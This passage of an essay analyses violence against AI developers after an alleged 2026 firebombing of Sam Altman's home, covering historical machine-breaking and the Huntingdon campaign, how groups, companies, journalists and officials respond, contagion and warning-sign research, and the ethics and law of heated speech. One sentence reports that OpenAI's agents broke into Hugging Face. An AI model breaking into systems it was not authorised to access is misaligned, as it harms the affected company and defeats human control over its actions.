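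Simpson and colleagues expect the benefit to shrink, or even reverse, if opponents convince the public that the radicals and moderates are one group. Some opponents attempted this in April 2026. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, blamed the rhetoric of "the pause/stop crowd", according to The Straits Times' *Anxiety, resentment around AI spur violence against tech’s figureheads*. He treated a group that bans lawbreaking and a group that practises it as a single crowd, although they had split over whether to break the law.

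The reaction that *The activist's dilemma* traced also begins when readers judge an action immoral. Blocking a road is enough to trigger it, and most people think setting fire to a family's home is much worse. In a survey by the polling organisation PRRI (2026), only 7% of Americans said they would justify their political allies damaging property in protest, and 6% said they would justify pushing or punching an opponent.

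Even if some moderates gained a few points of support, an attack has effects that a questionnaire doesn't measure. Victims may die, police may investigate the movement, and lawmakers may create new offences. The next two cases show how severe these effects can be.

### The Luddites

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that experts compared the attacks on Altman's home with resistance to machines during the Industrial Revolution. The Luddites were English textile workers who began breaking machinery in Nottinghamshire in 1811. Most objected to employers using machines to cut pay or to make shoddy goods with low-paid, untrained workers, rather than to the machines themselves.

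The Luddites made some gains at first. Some Nottingham employers raised wages, and in 1812 the House of Commons passed a bill to regulate the trade. The House of Lords rejected it. By then Parliament had already made breaking a stocking frame punishable by death, and the government had sent thousands of soldiers into the textile districts. In April 1812 Luddites in Yorkshire shot and killed William Horsfall, a mill owner. The authorities hanged 17 men at York the following January, three of them for his murder. By 1817 Yorkshire's mills had many more of the machines that the workers had tried to stop.

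Machine-breaking has worked better elsewhere. In the Swing riots of 1830, farm labourers across southern England destroyed threshing machines, and many farmers did not replace them for years. The punishment was again severe, with 19 people hanged and hundreds transported to Australia. But farmers lost little money by giving up the machines because labour was cheap, whereas an AI company deciding whether to replace a destroyed data centre would have billions of dollars at stake.

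### Huntingdon Life Sciences

The British campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences, a company that tested drugs and chemicals on animals, is a closer match because the campaigners wanted to close a particular business. The campaign, called Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty, started in 1999, two years after undercover television footage showed staff mistreating dogs. Its supporters pressured the company's banks, brokers, insurers and customers. Much of this was lawful protest, but some supporters threatened people and damaged their property, and in February 2001 attackers beat the managing director outside his home.

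For a few years the pressure was very effective, and few campaigns have isolated a company so thoroughly. It lost its bank, stockbrokers and insurer, and its share price collapsed. In 2005 the New York Stock Exchange postponed the company's listing at the last moment.

It survived because the British government helped it. The Bank of England gave it an account, and the state insured it when private firms would not. In 2001 Parliament gave the police new powers over protests outside homes. In 2005 it made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to harm an animal research organisation by threatening those who did business with it. The US Congress passed the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act in 2006. In 2009 a British court sent seven of the campaigners to prison for between four and eleven years. The campaign closed in 2014 with the company still in business. The number of animal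 procedures in Britain rose from about 2.6 million in 2001 to about 4.1 million in 2013, largely because laboratories were breeding more genetically modified mice.

AI companies are in a much stronger position than Huntingdon was. An activist might plausibly argue that the campaign against Huntingdon nearly won, and that the company would have failed if the government had been less willing to help. But a bank could drop Huntingdon at almost no cost because it was a small client, while a chip maker that dropped OpenAI would lose one of its largest customers. A government that opened a bank account for an animal-testing laboratory would also be very unlikely to abandon companies that it considers essential to competition with China.

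### Looking for an effect of the April attacks

Measuring how the April attacks changed opinion would require polls that asked the same question just before and just after them, but the nearest polls asked different questions. YouGov surveyed 1,099 Americans about AI between 31 March and 2 April, just before the Indianapolis shooting, and 54% said they felt cautious about advances in AI and 47% concerned. In YouGov's *Political Violence and Free Speech* (2026), conducted in late April, 84% of respondents said that politicians are never justified in calling for violence against their enemies. That poll was about political violence in general, so it can't show whether opinions about AI had changed.

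Public opinion was already turning against AI before the attacks. Quinnipiac University (2026) found more concern than excitement about AI in a poll it published on 30 March. Gallup found that the share of Generation Z who felt angry about AI had risen from 22% to 31%, while the share who felt excited had fallen from 36% to 22%, according to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* (2026). By October, more than 90% of Americans thought it very or somewhat important to set guardrails for AI, as International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports. Between April and October, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, researchers resigned in public, and the heads of the leading companies asked for a slower pace. Any of these events explains the support for guardrails better than the attacks do.

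The attacks changed what people argued about, at least for a while. In *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* (Duffy, 2026), the Stanford sociologist Doug McAdam says it is "not unusual" for movements like this one to "produce a radical flank". Some people online called the accused a hero, and *Online response to the attack on Sam Altman’s house* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a divide between generations. Such comments are a poor guide to public opinion, because people who are quietly appalled seldom post about it.

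Campaigners had to spend time explaining that they had nothing to do with the attack. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, called some of the public conversation about AI "not necessarily responsible", according to Fortune (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that other Silicon Valley figures accused AI's critics of inspiring violence. Technology companies looked for more bodyguards. No law or company policy that slows AI has been traced to the attacks.

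### What carries over to AI

The point about participation applies best to an AI slowdown, which needs votes in Congress, cooperation from engineers and officials, and eventually agreement between governments that distrust each other. All of these depend on winning over people who are not yet convinced, which an attack does not do.

Chenoweth's later work suggests that non-violent campaigns are faster than violent ones, lasting about three years on average in her data, compared with about nine. These campaigns were rebellions, so the figures are of little use for estimating how long a treaty would take. Some people who expect superintelligence within a few years may think that peaceful campaigning is too slow, but the figures don't support the idea that violence would be faster.

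The research gives less clear guidance on non-violent disruption. A blockade can mainly attract attention, and AI already gets plenty of that. But AI ranked well down voters' priorities in Shor's polling, so many people who want a slowdown are not yet voting for one. A well-chosen disruption might make a slowdown a higher priority for some of them, but it might also turn others away. Pull the Plug can count the likes on a video, but those come mostly from people who already agree. Campaigners could learn more by copying the M25 survey, ideally adding a comparison city where no protest took place and people heard little about one.

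A radical flank will help, if at all, only when the public can easily tell it apart from the moderates and it doesn't frighten anyone. PauseAI benefits from refusing to work with people who break the law, because this helps the public make that distinction. Stop AI made a poor choice when it chained a door, because this risked frightening people and gave prosecutors a reason to talk about public safety instead of AI.

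The effects would not be the same size for critics of AI. Wasow studied a stigmatised minority seeking rights from a white majority, whereas AI's critics belong to every party and already have the support of most of the public. They therefore have more support to lose than the protesters of 1968 did.

Attacks seem unlikely to frighten lawmakers into regulating AI, because in both historical cases the laws Parliament passed protected the targets of the attacks. Wasow also mentions research in which riots frightened governments into spending more on welfare, so a defender of violence could hope otherwise.

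## Responding in the first days after an attack

An attacker has little control over how his attack affects his cause, and much less than the campaigners, companies, reporters and officials who respond to it. Most of them speak within hours, when they know least. A bad response can cause *escalation*, meaning it makes further or more serious attacks, threats or repression more likely.

In the five days after the firebombing of Altman's home on Friday 10 April 2026, at least four false or unsupported claims spread.

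| Early claim | Who made it | What people soon learned |
|---|---|---|
| A magazine article led to the attack | Altman, by implication | The accused had been posting about AI for months before the article came out |
| The accused was a PauseAI activist | Commentators online | He had posted 34 messages in two years and had no role in the group, according to PauseAI |
| Someone attacked the house again on Sunday | Local and national press | OpenAI said the gunfire had nothing to do with Altman |
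| The firebombing was part of a coordinated plan | A local news site | The FBI had called it planned, which one person can manage alone |

This could have happened without anyone lying. Altman was writing in the middle of the night, hours after someone had set fire to his gate. People in that position shouldn't have to work out what to say on their own, so it helps to decide in advance who will do what.

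### Campaign groups

A group whose cause the attacker seems to share should do five things, roughly in this order:

1. Condemn the attack the same day, without mentioning the victim's faults or the importance of the cause. A condemnation followed by "but" sounds like an excuse, and a frightened victim may hear it as a threat.
2. Search chat servers, mailing lists and event records for the suspect, and publish any link. If an opponent finds it first, people will assume that the group was hiding it.
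3. Stop deleting messages, and switch off automatic deletion. Lost messages might have shown whether the suspect had help, or cleared the group of suspicion.
4. Offer the records to investigators, and let one person speak for the group. Otherwise reporters will quote whichever member is angriest.
5. Leave the group's own campaign for another week.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, condemned the attack on the day it happened. In fewer than 100 words, *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026) expresses relief that nobody was hurt, asks the police to hold those responsible to account, and rejects violence and intimidation "of any kind". Aguirre didn't use the occasion to argue about AI. He also didn't mention that the institute is PauseAI's largest single funder. Leaving this out was reasonable on 10 April, but the institute would have done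 well to add it once PauseAI's contact with the accused became public.

PauseAI had a harder job, because the accused had used its server. In its statement, the group gave the number of his messages and said that moderators had flagged one as ambiguous and issued a warning. It also admitted that after the attack it banned him and a moderator began removing his messages, which was its routine for banned users. Others stopped the moderator when they realised that investigators might need the messages. The group was right to admit this, since the deletion would have looked far worse if someone else had revealed it. The routine was a mistake, though, and any group that runs a server should copy a banned user's messages before removing them.

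PauseAI's disclosure didn't say when the flagged message was posted. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* (2026), citing the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, dates it to early December, four months before the attack, and reports that a moderator warned the accused that calls for violence would lead to a ban. PauseAI had good reason not to reprint the message, but it could have published the date and said that investigators had the text.

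Much of the rest of the statement is advocacy. PauseAI argued that without organised, peaceful movements, desperate people would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. Mowshowitz, in TheZvi, praises the group for condemning the attack unequivocally but thinks that this sort of talk risks inflaming the situation "without much to gain". PauseAI's argument is plausible, and a sociologist could make it without offence, but when a campaign group makes it two days after a firebombing, it can sound like a warning about what will happen if people don't listen to the group. PauseAI also claimed that most people already want advanced AI development paused, which invited an argument about polls at a very bad time.

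Mowshowitz was much harsher about a statement by the Stop AI founder who had fasted outside Anthropic, calling the statement "quite bad". Stop AI says it had removed this founder the year before, but Mowshowitz still described him as a member, as many readers would have. A group that has parted with a well-known member needs to say so again in its first statement after an attack.

### Companies

A company's first task is to make sure that everyone is safe, including people who aren't public figures. Prosecutors allege that the accused tried to kill both Altman and a security guard at Altman's house, according to Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026), and security staff put out the fire. Guards and receptionists work closest to the entrance and usually have the least say in how the company protects them. The accused allegedly carried a list of other AI executives, so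 police and OpenAI also had to warn rival companies at once, before anyone knew whether he had acted alone.

The first public statement needs to cover only whether anyone is hurt, whether the danger is over and what staff should do. OpenAI kept close to this on the Friday. *Molotov cocktail thrown at Sam Altman's home, man arrested* (Dockery and Camino Gonzalez, 2026) reports that the company said nobody was hurt and thanked the police. On Monday, a spokesperson quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer condemned all such violence, regardless of the victim's employer or views on AI. This was the company's best sentence that week, because it also covered critics such as Marcus, who had reported a call for violence against him. The same day, OpenAI said there was no sign that Sunday's gunfire had targeted Altman, even though it would have gained sympathy by letting the story of a second attack stand.

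Altman's own post was more mixed. He published a photograph of his husband and child, hoping it would dissuade the next attacker, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*. He accepted that much criticism of the industry comes from sincere concern, and called for less heated rhetoric. But he also mentioned an "incendiary article" about him, evidently a New Yorker investigation published that week. SFist's *Young Man Who Allegedly Came From Texas to Kill Sam Altman* (2026) reports that he recalled a warning that the article could make things more dangerous for him and wrote that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives".

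Mother Jones (2026) rightly called the implication that the article had caused the attack unsubstantiated. The Decoder reports that the accused had published six long posts about AI between January and March. He had also probably checked into a San Francisco hotel on the Monday of the week in which the article appeared, so the article is unlikely to have prompted the trip. Altman later withdrew the word "incendiary", saying he had chosen it badly after a tough day. It was decent of him to withdraw it, and few people would write better in his place, so a colleague who slept that night should read such a post before it is published.

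People easily believe that a story caused a crime. *When severe violence becomes a script* (Mohiyeddini, 2026) describes the 2002 Texas trial of a mother who had drowned her children. The state's expert witness testified that a television drama had recently shown a mother who did the same and was acquitted as insane, and prosecutors suggested that the defendant had copied it. The jury rejected her insanity defence. No such episode existed, and an appeals court reversed the conviction in 2005.

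Mohiyeddini proposes a stricter test for this kind of claim. Resemblance between a story and an act proves little, because people already inclined to violence seek out material that suits them. Anyone who blames the story should be able to point to a dated change in the attacker's plans after exposure to it. Mohiyeddini offers this as a hypothesis about a very different crime, but it is a sensible test for attacks on AI developers too. By this test, the evidence so far does not implicate the New Yorker article. It is still unclear whether PauseAI's server affected the accused, who, as Mowshowitz points out, may have joined because he was already afraid.

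A week after the attack, without waiting for such evidence, OpenAI's policy chief, Lehane, called some of the conversation about AI irresponsible and added that ideas of this kind "do have consequences", according to Fortune. The obvious reply, which Gizmodo made, is that AI executives had spread the same warnings themselves, partly to sell their products. In Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, Casey Newton makes a more careful version of this argument against Altman's call for calm. He quotes a 2015 post in which Altman described superhuman machine intelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, stresses that none of this means Altman deserved to be attacked.

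Newton agrees with Altman that people who can control AI through votes and laws are less likely to turn to violence. His stronger point is that OpenAI has lobbied against several such laws. The company also had a sheriff deliver a subpoena to the home of a man who was campaigning for one of them. A company may lawfully do both, but it would be wise not to send anyone to a critic's home in the weeks after an attack on someone's home.

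### Do publicised attacks lead to more?

Much of the advice to journalists, and some of the advice to companies, assumes that one attack can inspire another. The best-known evidence comes from *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings* (Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues, 2015), which uses a type of model also applied to earthquakes and burglaries. In the model, killings happen at some background rate, and each one also raises the chance of another. This extra chance is greatest at first and then fades.

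They fitted the model to 176 American mass killings with firearms between 2006 and 2013. On average, each killing led to 0.30 more, and the effect lasted 13 days. The expected number of extra killings within t days of the first is therefore

0.30 × (1 − e^(−t/13))

which is 0.12 after a week, 0.19 after 13 days and 0.27 after a month. For 188 school shootings the total was 0.22, with almost the same duration.

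The killings that followed were no closer geographically to the first one than chance would predict. This would make sense if people heard about the first killing on national news, but Towers and colleagues didn't measure news coverage and tested only whether killings cluster in time. They acknowledge that flaws in the data could have produced the pattern.

They found no significant contagion among shootings with three or fewer deaths, and suggest that these are too common to cause a sensation. This doesn't show that an attack that kills nobody, such as the one on Altman's home, is unlikely to inspire others. The estimate for the smaller shootings was 0.28, nearly the same as for the mass killings, but its margin of error ran from zero to 0.62, so the data were too noisy to show whether the smaller shootings were contagious. School shootings, which did appear contagious, killed only one person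 on average.

Researchers disagree about whether the effect exists. Mohiyeddini's review cites Lankford and Tomek, who used a different definition and model and found no clustering beyond chance. It also cites Fox and colleagues, who found that shootings increase news coverage but that coverage has little detectable short-term effect on shootings. The evidence on suicide is firmer. After reports of a celebrity's suicide, suicides rise by about 13% over the next month or two, with a further rise in those by the reported method. Reports about people who coped with a crisis are associated with fewer suicides, so the content of coverage matters as well as the amount.

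The criminologist Ray Surette believes the media seldom give anyone a motive for a crime, but can supply a technique, a target or a date to someone who already has a motive. If he is right, reporters do more harm by describing how an attacker reached his victim than by explaining his motive.

There have been too few attacks on AI developers to run such a study. If the 0.30 figure did apply to them, each attack would have roughly a one in four chance of directly inspiring at least one more. Companies don't need to be convinced of this to add guards for a few weeks, because doing so costs them little. The 13-day estimate has a margin of error from about four days to 47, so keeping the extra protection for seven weeks would be cautious.

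### Journalists

In *Don't Name Them, Don't Show Them, But Report Everything Else* (2018), the criminologists Adam Lankford and Eric Madfis ask news organisations to leave out the names and pictures of mass killers, including past ones, but otherwise to report the crimes in as much detail as they like. They want to deny fame to people who kill for it. As *Towards a Functional Account of Mass-Shooting* explains, someone who craves fame can learn from the news that a shooting brings it almost immediately, without the talent or years of practice that sport or music would take. A manifesto can increase that fame.

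Many editors object that names are basic facts. Publishing the correct name protects innocent people, and would have done so in 2012, when several news organisations named the wrong brother as the gunman at Sandy Hook Elementary School. A name also lets former teachers, colleagues and moderators come forward with what they know. And if Fox and colleagues are right that coverage has little short-term effect, leaving out a name may not prevent anything.

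These critics are right that there is little evidence that withholding names deters attackers. But most readers lose very little when a national story leaves out the name of a 20-year-old they had never heard of, so it doesn't take much evidence to justify the omission. The case for omitting the name is weaker for local papers and court reporters, whose readers may know the accused. They can print the name once, low in the story, and keep it out of headlines.

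The proposal needs one change for political attacks. A political attacker wants people to read his message, rather than just know his name as a fame-seeker does, and "report everything else" would allow reporters to publish that message. The public needs to know if people are attacking others over AI, so reports should still include the motive, but only as a summary in the reporter's own words.

| Detail | What to print | Error it prevents |
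|---|---|---|
| Name and portrait | At most once, away from the headline, unless the suspect is at large | Making the attacker famous |
| Motive | A summary, credited to police or court papers | Hiding a real danger, or treating an allegation as fact |
| Attacker's writings | No long extracts and no links | Publishing his message for him |
| Method | The kind of attack, without the details | Teaching the next attacker |
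| Victim's home | The city | Guiding the next attacker to the door |
| Links to a group | What the group did or didn't do, with its reply | Blaming thousands of members for one person |

The worst failure in April was the coverage of Altman's home. When the San Francisco Standard reported the Sunday gunfire, it printed his address with a picture of the outside of the house, according to a complaint that Mowshowitz reproduces. Mowshowitz calls this the most irresponsible reaction of all, although he accepts that a determined person could have found the address anyway. That doesn't excuse printing it, because an impulsive person may give up after a few minutes of searching, and readers had no use for the address. Other outlets were careless too, naming the neighbourhood or even the street.

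Its story also said that the house "appeared" to have been the target of a second attack. That hedge was fair on Sunday, but others dropped it as they repeated the story. On Tuesday, a day after OpenAI's denial, Fortune (2026) still called the firebombing the "first attack on his home".

Fortune also ran an Associated Press report on the firebombing under a headline that invited readers to "meet" the accused and called him a "doomer". *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) is sober apart from its headline. It attributes the allegations to the authorities and quotes both PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute. Newsmax put a much plainer headline on a later version of the story, so editors could announce the news without presenting the accused as a personality or labelling everyone who shares his fears.

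The Decoder made other mistakes. Its headline states as fact that the accused carried out the attack, though no court has decided this, and the article reprints several passages from his essays. It also described him as a likely follower of PauseAI, but it added the group's denial the same day, left the earlier text in place, and dated both updates. Outlets should make corrections this way so that readers who saw the first version can see what changed.

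### Officials

Police and prosecutors know more than anyone else in the first days, and people tend to repeat their words without the qualifications. Matt Cobo, acting head of the FBI's San Francisco office, said at a press conference that the attack was "planned, targeted and extremely serious". SFist reported that he was suggesting the attack was part of a coordinated plan. Cobo hadn't said so, but he could have prevented the misreading by saying whether investigators were looking for anyone else. Neighbours and other executives also needed that information more than a description of the attack.

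Officials most often get ahead of the evidence when they describe the motive. District attorney Brooke Jenkins said that a man could have lost his life "over differences of opinion and concerns", KQED reported. The next day, public defender Diamond Ward said her client had been in a mental health crisis and called the case a "property crime, at best". By then the US attorney had promised to treat the case as domestic terrorism. A judge did not order a mental health evaluation until May, according to WTOP News' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026).

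An arrest and a possible life sentence already show the public how seriously the state takes an attack and help deter others, which are the two reasons a prosecutor could give for using strong language. The word "terrorism" adds a claim about the attacker's purpose that the trial may not support, and it might appeal to someone who would rather be seen as fighting for a cause than as a vandal. Ward's description went too far in the other direction, given what the accused allegedly told the guards at OpenAI, but a defence lawyer, unlike a prosecutor, is supposed to speak for one side.

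Jenkins responded better when Ward accused her of seeking favour with a billionaire. She said her office would act the same way for "any average San Franciscan", according to WOKV's *Attorney for suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s home* (2026). Her reply kept attention on the act and on equal treatment, without her having to discuss AI.

Politicians and their advisers have less evidence than prosecutors and are more tempted to blame opponents. Mowshowitz describes a White House official who treated talk of extinction as close to incitement, and he finds this especially alarming from someone in government. His alarm is justified, because people who hear an official say this may reasonably fear being investigated for signing a letter. Officials should name the offence and the person charged, without mentioning people who merely share that person's views on AI.

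### Warning signs before an attack

People who attack prominent figures seldom threaten them first, so a company can't rely on receiving a warning. Friends, relatives and strangers online are more likely to receive one. *Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014), a study of 119 lone-actor terrorists, found that other people generally knew about the offender's grievance, extreme views or intention to use violence. In 64% of cases, family or friends knew of this intention. The attacks were rarely sudden, and the offenders regularly had some contact with a wider movement.

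Researchers call this *leakage*. Estimates of how common it is vary with the definition and the sample. A study by the London think tank RUSI (2016) found it in only 46% of the lone attackers in its sample. Religiously inspired attackers were much more likely than right-wing ones to leak to family or friends. The figures in *Bombing Alone* may overstate leakage among attackers who succeed, because the sample includes people whose plans failed, and a plan is more likely to fail if someone hears about it.

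In the San Francisco case, several people had noticed signs of trouble before the attack. PauseAI and Stop AI both say they had warned the accused. His parents said afterward that he had recently developed mental health problems and that they had been trying to get him treatment. Each sign was weak by itself, and there is no indication that any of these people knew what the others had seen.

Warning signs are easier to recognize after an attack than before it. Suppose a server has 10,000 members, one of whom is planning an attack and has a 50% chance of hinting at it there. If one in 200 of the other members also writes something that sounds like a hint, moderators will see about 50 false alarms, and any given hint has only about a 1% chance of coming from the attacker. Reporting them all would overwhelm the police and drive worried people away from the server.

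Now suppose moderators follow up each hint and look for a second sign, such as a named target, travel plans or an attempt to get a weapon. If they find one in half of the real cases and in one in 100 of the false alarms, the chance that a person with both signs is the attacker rises to about one in three. These numbers are invented, but they show why a follow-up question is much more useful than a warning, which a member can obey by keeping quiet.

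Personal traits are a poor substitute for a second sign. *The Base Rate Study* compared lone-actor terrorists with a sample of the general population and found that the terrorists were more likely to be unemployed or to have a diagnosed mental disorder. But millions of unemployed or mentally ill people will never attack anyone, so moderators should go by what a person says and does.

A moderator or friend who sees a possible warning sign can proceed as follows:

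1. If the person names a target or a time, has a weapon, or seems to be on the way, call the emergency number immediately, and then warn the target if possible. Certainty isn't necessary, and waiting for it could cost a life.
2. Otherwise, save the whole conversation with its dates and the account name before anyone deletes it or bans the user. A single line out of context may look more or less serious than it was.
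3. Ask the person privately what they meant and how they are. Someone who already knows them should do this if possible. A public rebuke would humiliate them and end the conversation.
4. Show the message to a second moderator, and ask moderators of related groups whether they have seen anything similar. Share only the worrying messages, not everything the person has written.
5. If the answers are evasive or alarming, report the exact words to the police or, in the United States, to the FBI. Say what is known and what is a guess, and don't investigate in person.
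6. If the answers are reassuring, write down the decision and check again after a week or two, because a person's state of mind can change quickly.

Some campaigners will be reluctant to take the fifth step, since police have already classed peaceful critics of data centres as "anti-tech extremism". A police visit to someone in psychosis can also end badly. These are good reasons to report only specific conduct, mention any illness and ask for officers trained to deal with it, but they don't justify keeping quiet about a named target.

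The hardest decision is whether to ban a member who promotes violence. The group can't let him continue on its server, and a ban protects other members and shows where the group stands. But a ban also separates him from the people most likely to notice if he gets worse. If there is no immediate danger, moderators can stop him from posting and have one person keep writing to him.

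## Keeping the debate open and peaceful

A moderator who is worried about one member can read that person's messages. Campaigners, executives and officials talk about AI to millions of strangers without that kind of information, and they have to choose their words carefully at all times, not only after an attack. Warning people that AI may kill everyone almost always frightens some of them, and a very small number of those people are dangerous.

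### Whether speakers are to blame for what strangers do

If superintelligent AI is dangerous, voters and lawmakers need to hear about it, and if it isn't, critics can only show this in an open argument. Some people nevertheless think campaigners should stop warning about it. After the firebombing of Altman's home, the commentator Shoshana Weissmann wrote that people "promoting the idea of AI ending humanity" were contributing to such acts, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (TheZvi). The main weakness of her position is the one Mowshowitz points out, that she offered no argument that the idea is false.

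Jordyn Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, argues in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (2026) that people who expect the world to end tolerate more risk and become more willing to support extreme acts. She gives the example of the Islamic State, which used a vision of the end times to mobilise its followers. She wants companies to avoid "doomerism" and rely on facts instead of fear, but without hiding the risks of AI.

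Abrams cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans believed they were living in the end times, but this counts against her argument. That is roughly 100 million adults, and hardly any of them have attacked anyone over it, so expecting a catastrophe can't be much of a cause of violence by itself. It may still matter for someone who is already unstable. Abrams also mentions a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader had come to see AI as a threat, but none of the dead were AI developers. Her examples of alarming talk include Altman telling senators that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong". It is hard to see how anyone could warn about AI at all if that is too apocalyptic.

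Others hold that speakers aren't to blame for what strangers do. Mowshowitz accepts much of this, and thinks a group isn't responsible for everyone who posts on its public server or repeats its slogans. This seems right. If a doctor publishes evidence that a drug company hid deaths, and a bereaved parent then attacks the company's director, the doctor has done nothing wrong. But people can have reasons to choose their words carefully even when nobody could blame them for the result. The doctor would do well not to call the director a child-killer, because the phrase wouldn't make the evidence any clearer.

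Mowshowitz's view lies between these positions. He asks campaigners to stop calling developers "murderers" or "evil", even if they think the words are accurate. He also objects to saying that the companies "brought this on themselves", or that violence is the inevitable result of nobody stopping them. But he defends stating a probability of catastrophe, and saying without qualification that one thing will lead to another if the speaker is more than about 90% sure. He accepts the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* because it describes cause and effect, but rejects "Anyone who is trying to build it is a mass murderer" because it assigns guilt to a person.

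The best argument for drawing the line there is that anyone can work out what listeners would lose without a phrase, even though nobody can measure how much it raises the chance of an attack. If a campaigner stops giving a probability, her listeners lose the warning. If she replaces "murderer" with "he says this could kill everyone, and he is still building it", they learn more. "Murderer" is also inaccurate, since superintelligence hasn't killed anybody.

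A campaigner who thinks an executive is doing something monstrous might answer that mild language is dishonest too, because it hides part of what she believes. This is a good objection to a rule against all moral criticism, and Mowshowitz comes close to such a rule when he contrasts cause and effect with "moral blame". A rule is easier to defend if it lets people condemn what executives do and excludes only words that define them as killers.

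### Some sentences to test

Trying this on real statements helps. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he posted that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* reports that another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next decade above 10%. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares, writing as So8res (2026), asked whether it is moral to build something that threatens everyone because you expect to do it more safely than your competitors. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a public statement accusing the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it.

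The table paraphrases these statements and adds a few others.

| Sentence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| There is more than a 10% chance that AI wipes us out within a decade | Acceptable | It gives a number and a date that others can dispute |
| If anyone builds it, everyone dies | Acceptable from someone who is nearly certain | It describes cause and effect; someone who believes 10% should say 10% |
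| They are gambling with our lives | Acceptable | It condemns a choice that the companies could change |
| Is it moral to build this because a rival would be worse? | Acceptable | It asks for a defence and leaves room for one |
| Anthropic warns about this technology and races to build it | Acceptable | It compares a company's words with its conduct |
| Somebody has to stop these people | Needs rewriting | It doesn't say who or how; "Congress has to stop this" does |
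| AI executives are mass murderers | Over the line | It adds guilt but no information about the danger |
| What did they expect? | Over the line, after an attack | It treats the attack as a fair result |

"Gambling with our lives" is the hardest phrase to judge, because it accuses named companies of recklessness. But Coxon needs it to make his main point, that the companies are taking a risk on other people's behalf. He also said that "the people building AI" earnestly believe it could kill us all by the end of the decade. This claim is too sweeping, though not dangerous. Some of them do believe it, but thousands of people build AI, and he can't speak for all of them.

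Soares also calls Anthropic's communications "slimy". This may make the company's staff less willing to listen to him, but campaigners can be peaceful without being polite, and newspaper columnists use insults like this every week.

Mowshowitz's list of acceptable phrases includes calling Anthropic's Mythos model a "weapon of mass destruction". He says he is open to argument about individual phrases, and this one should probably come off the list. Governments have gone to war over weapons of mass destruction, and listeners would learn more from a description of what the model can do.

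Prospect's article makes a different complaint, that talk of extinction persuades the public to defer to the industry. When Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that Hubinger's estimate of 10% was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only respond with shock. The linguist Emily Bender objects to how journalists decide who counts as an expert in such coverage. This is a fair criticism of the interview. The obvious next question was how Hubinger had reached his estimate, and a debate isn't very open if nobody asks this, even if the language is calm.

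### What American law forbids

The leading case on incitement is *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Ohio had convicted a Ku Klux Klan leader who spoke at a filmed rally about possibly taking revenge on the government. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It held that a state may punish someone for advocating force or lawbreaking only if two conditions are met:

- the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action, and
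- the speech is likely to produce it.

In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the Court applied this test to a demonstrator who said the crowd would take the street "later" or "again." The Court protected his speech because he wasn't urging anyone to act immediately.

Every sentence in the table is therefore lawful in the United States, including the one about mass murderers. Malm's case for sabotage is also lawful, since he makes it in a book and not to a crowd at a gate. Someone who urged an angry crowd outside an executive's house to break in would probably not be protected. The law permits far more speech than Mowshowitz's advice does, and it should, because a campaigner who breaks the law can go to prison, whereas ignoring his advice loses her some people's respect. The officials enforcing the law may also dislike her cause.

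A threat can be a crime even if nobody acts on it. *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) concerned a man who had sent a singer hundreds of unwanted messages over about two years, some of which suggested that he was watching her or wanted her dead. Colorado had convicted him on the basis that a reasonable person would find the messages threatening. The U.S. Supreme Court held that prosecutors must also show that the sender was at least reckless, meaning that he knew there was a substantial risk people would take his words as a threat of violence and sent them anyway.

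This protects people who speak clumsily about AI executives, including some who are mentally ill and don't realise how they sound. But the people who receive their messages are just as frightened. Police and security staff can still take precautions over a message that would never lead to a conviction.

These rules restrict governments, so a forum can ban a member for speech that no court could punish. Other countries set different limits. In Britain, where PauseAI and Pull the Plug hold protests, the Terrorism Act 2006 makes it an offence to publish a statement that the public is likely to understand as encouraging terrorism, including by glorifying it. Publishers can be guilty even if they didn't intend to encourage terrorism, as long as they were reckless about whether the statement would. A British activist who praises an attacker online takes a legal risk that an American doesn't.

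### "Stochastic terrorism"

*Stochastic terrorism* means public speech that makes violence by a listener more likely, although nobody can predict who will act or when. People often use the term when they want to blame speakers for violence but the speech doesn't legally count as incitement. Mowshowitz quotes a pseudonymous writer, Tenobrus, who calls the idea unfalsifiable. Tenobrus points out that the left has used it against Republicans and the right has used it against people protesting about immigration enforcement.

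The accusation is hard to test. Suppose a warning about AI reaches ten million people and raises each person's chance of committing an attack in a given year by one in 50 million. The expected result is 0.2 extra attacks a year. If two attacks a year would happen anyway, it would take about 200 years of data to distinguish the increase from chance, so neither a campaigner accused of causing the extra attacks nor her accuser could ever prove their case.

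Tenobrus is therefore right that this is a bad way to assign blame. But words may still have an effect, and even an effect too small to detect can kill someone. This is another reason to prefer less hostile wording when it gives listeners the same information.

Another commenter answered Tenobrus with the words attributed to Henry II, "who will rid me of this troublesome priest", after which four knights killed Archbishop Thomas Becket. Tenobrus replied that this was incitement. Henry was speaking to men who served him and wanted his favour, whereas most campaigners have no such power over strangers. The leader of a small, devoted group may have something like it, though, and should be more careful than someone writing for the public.

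### Applying the same standard to AI's supporters

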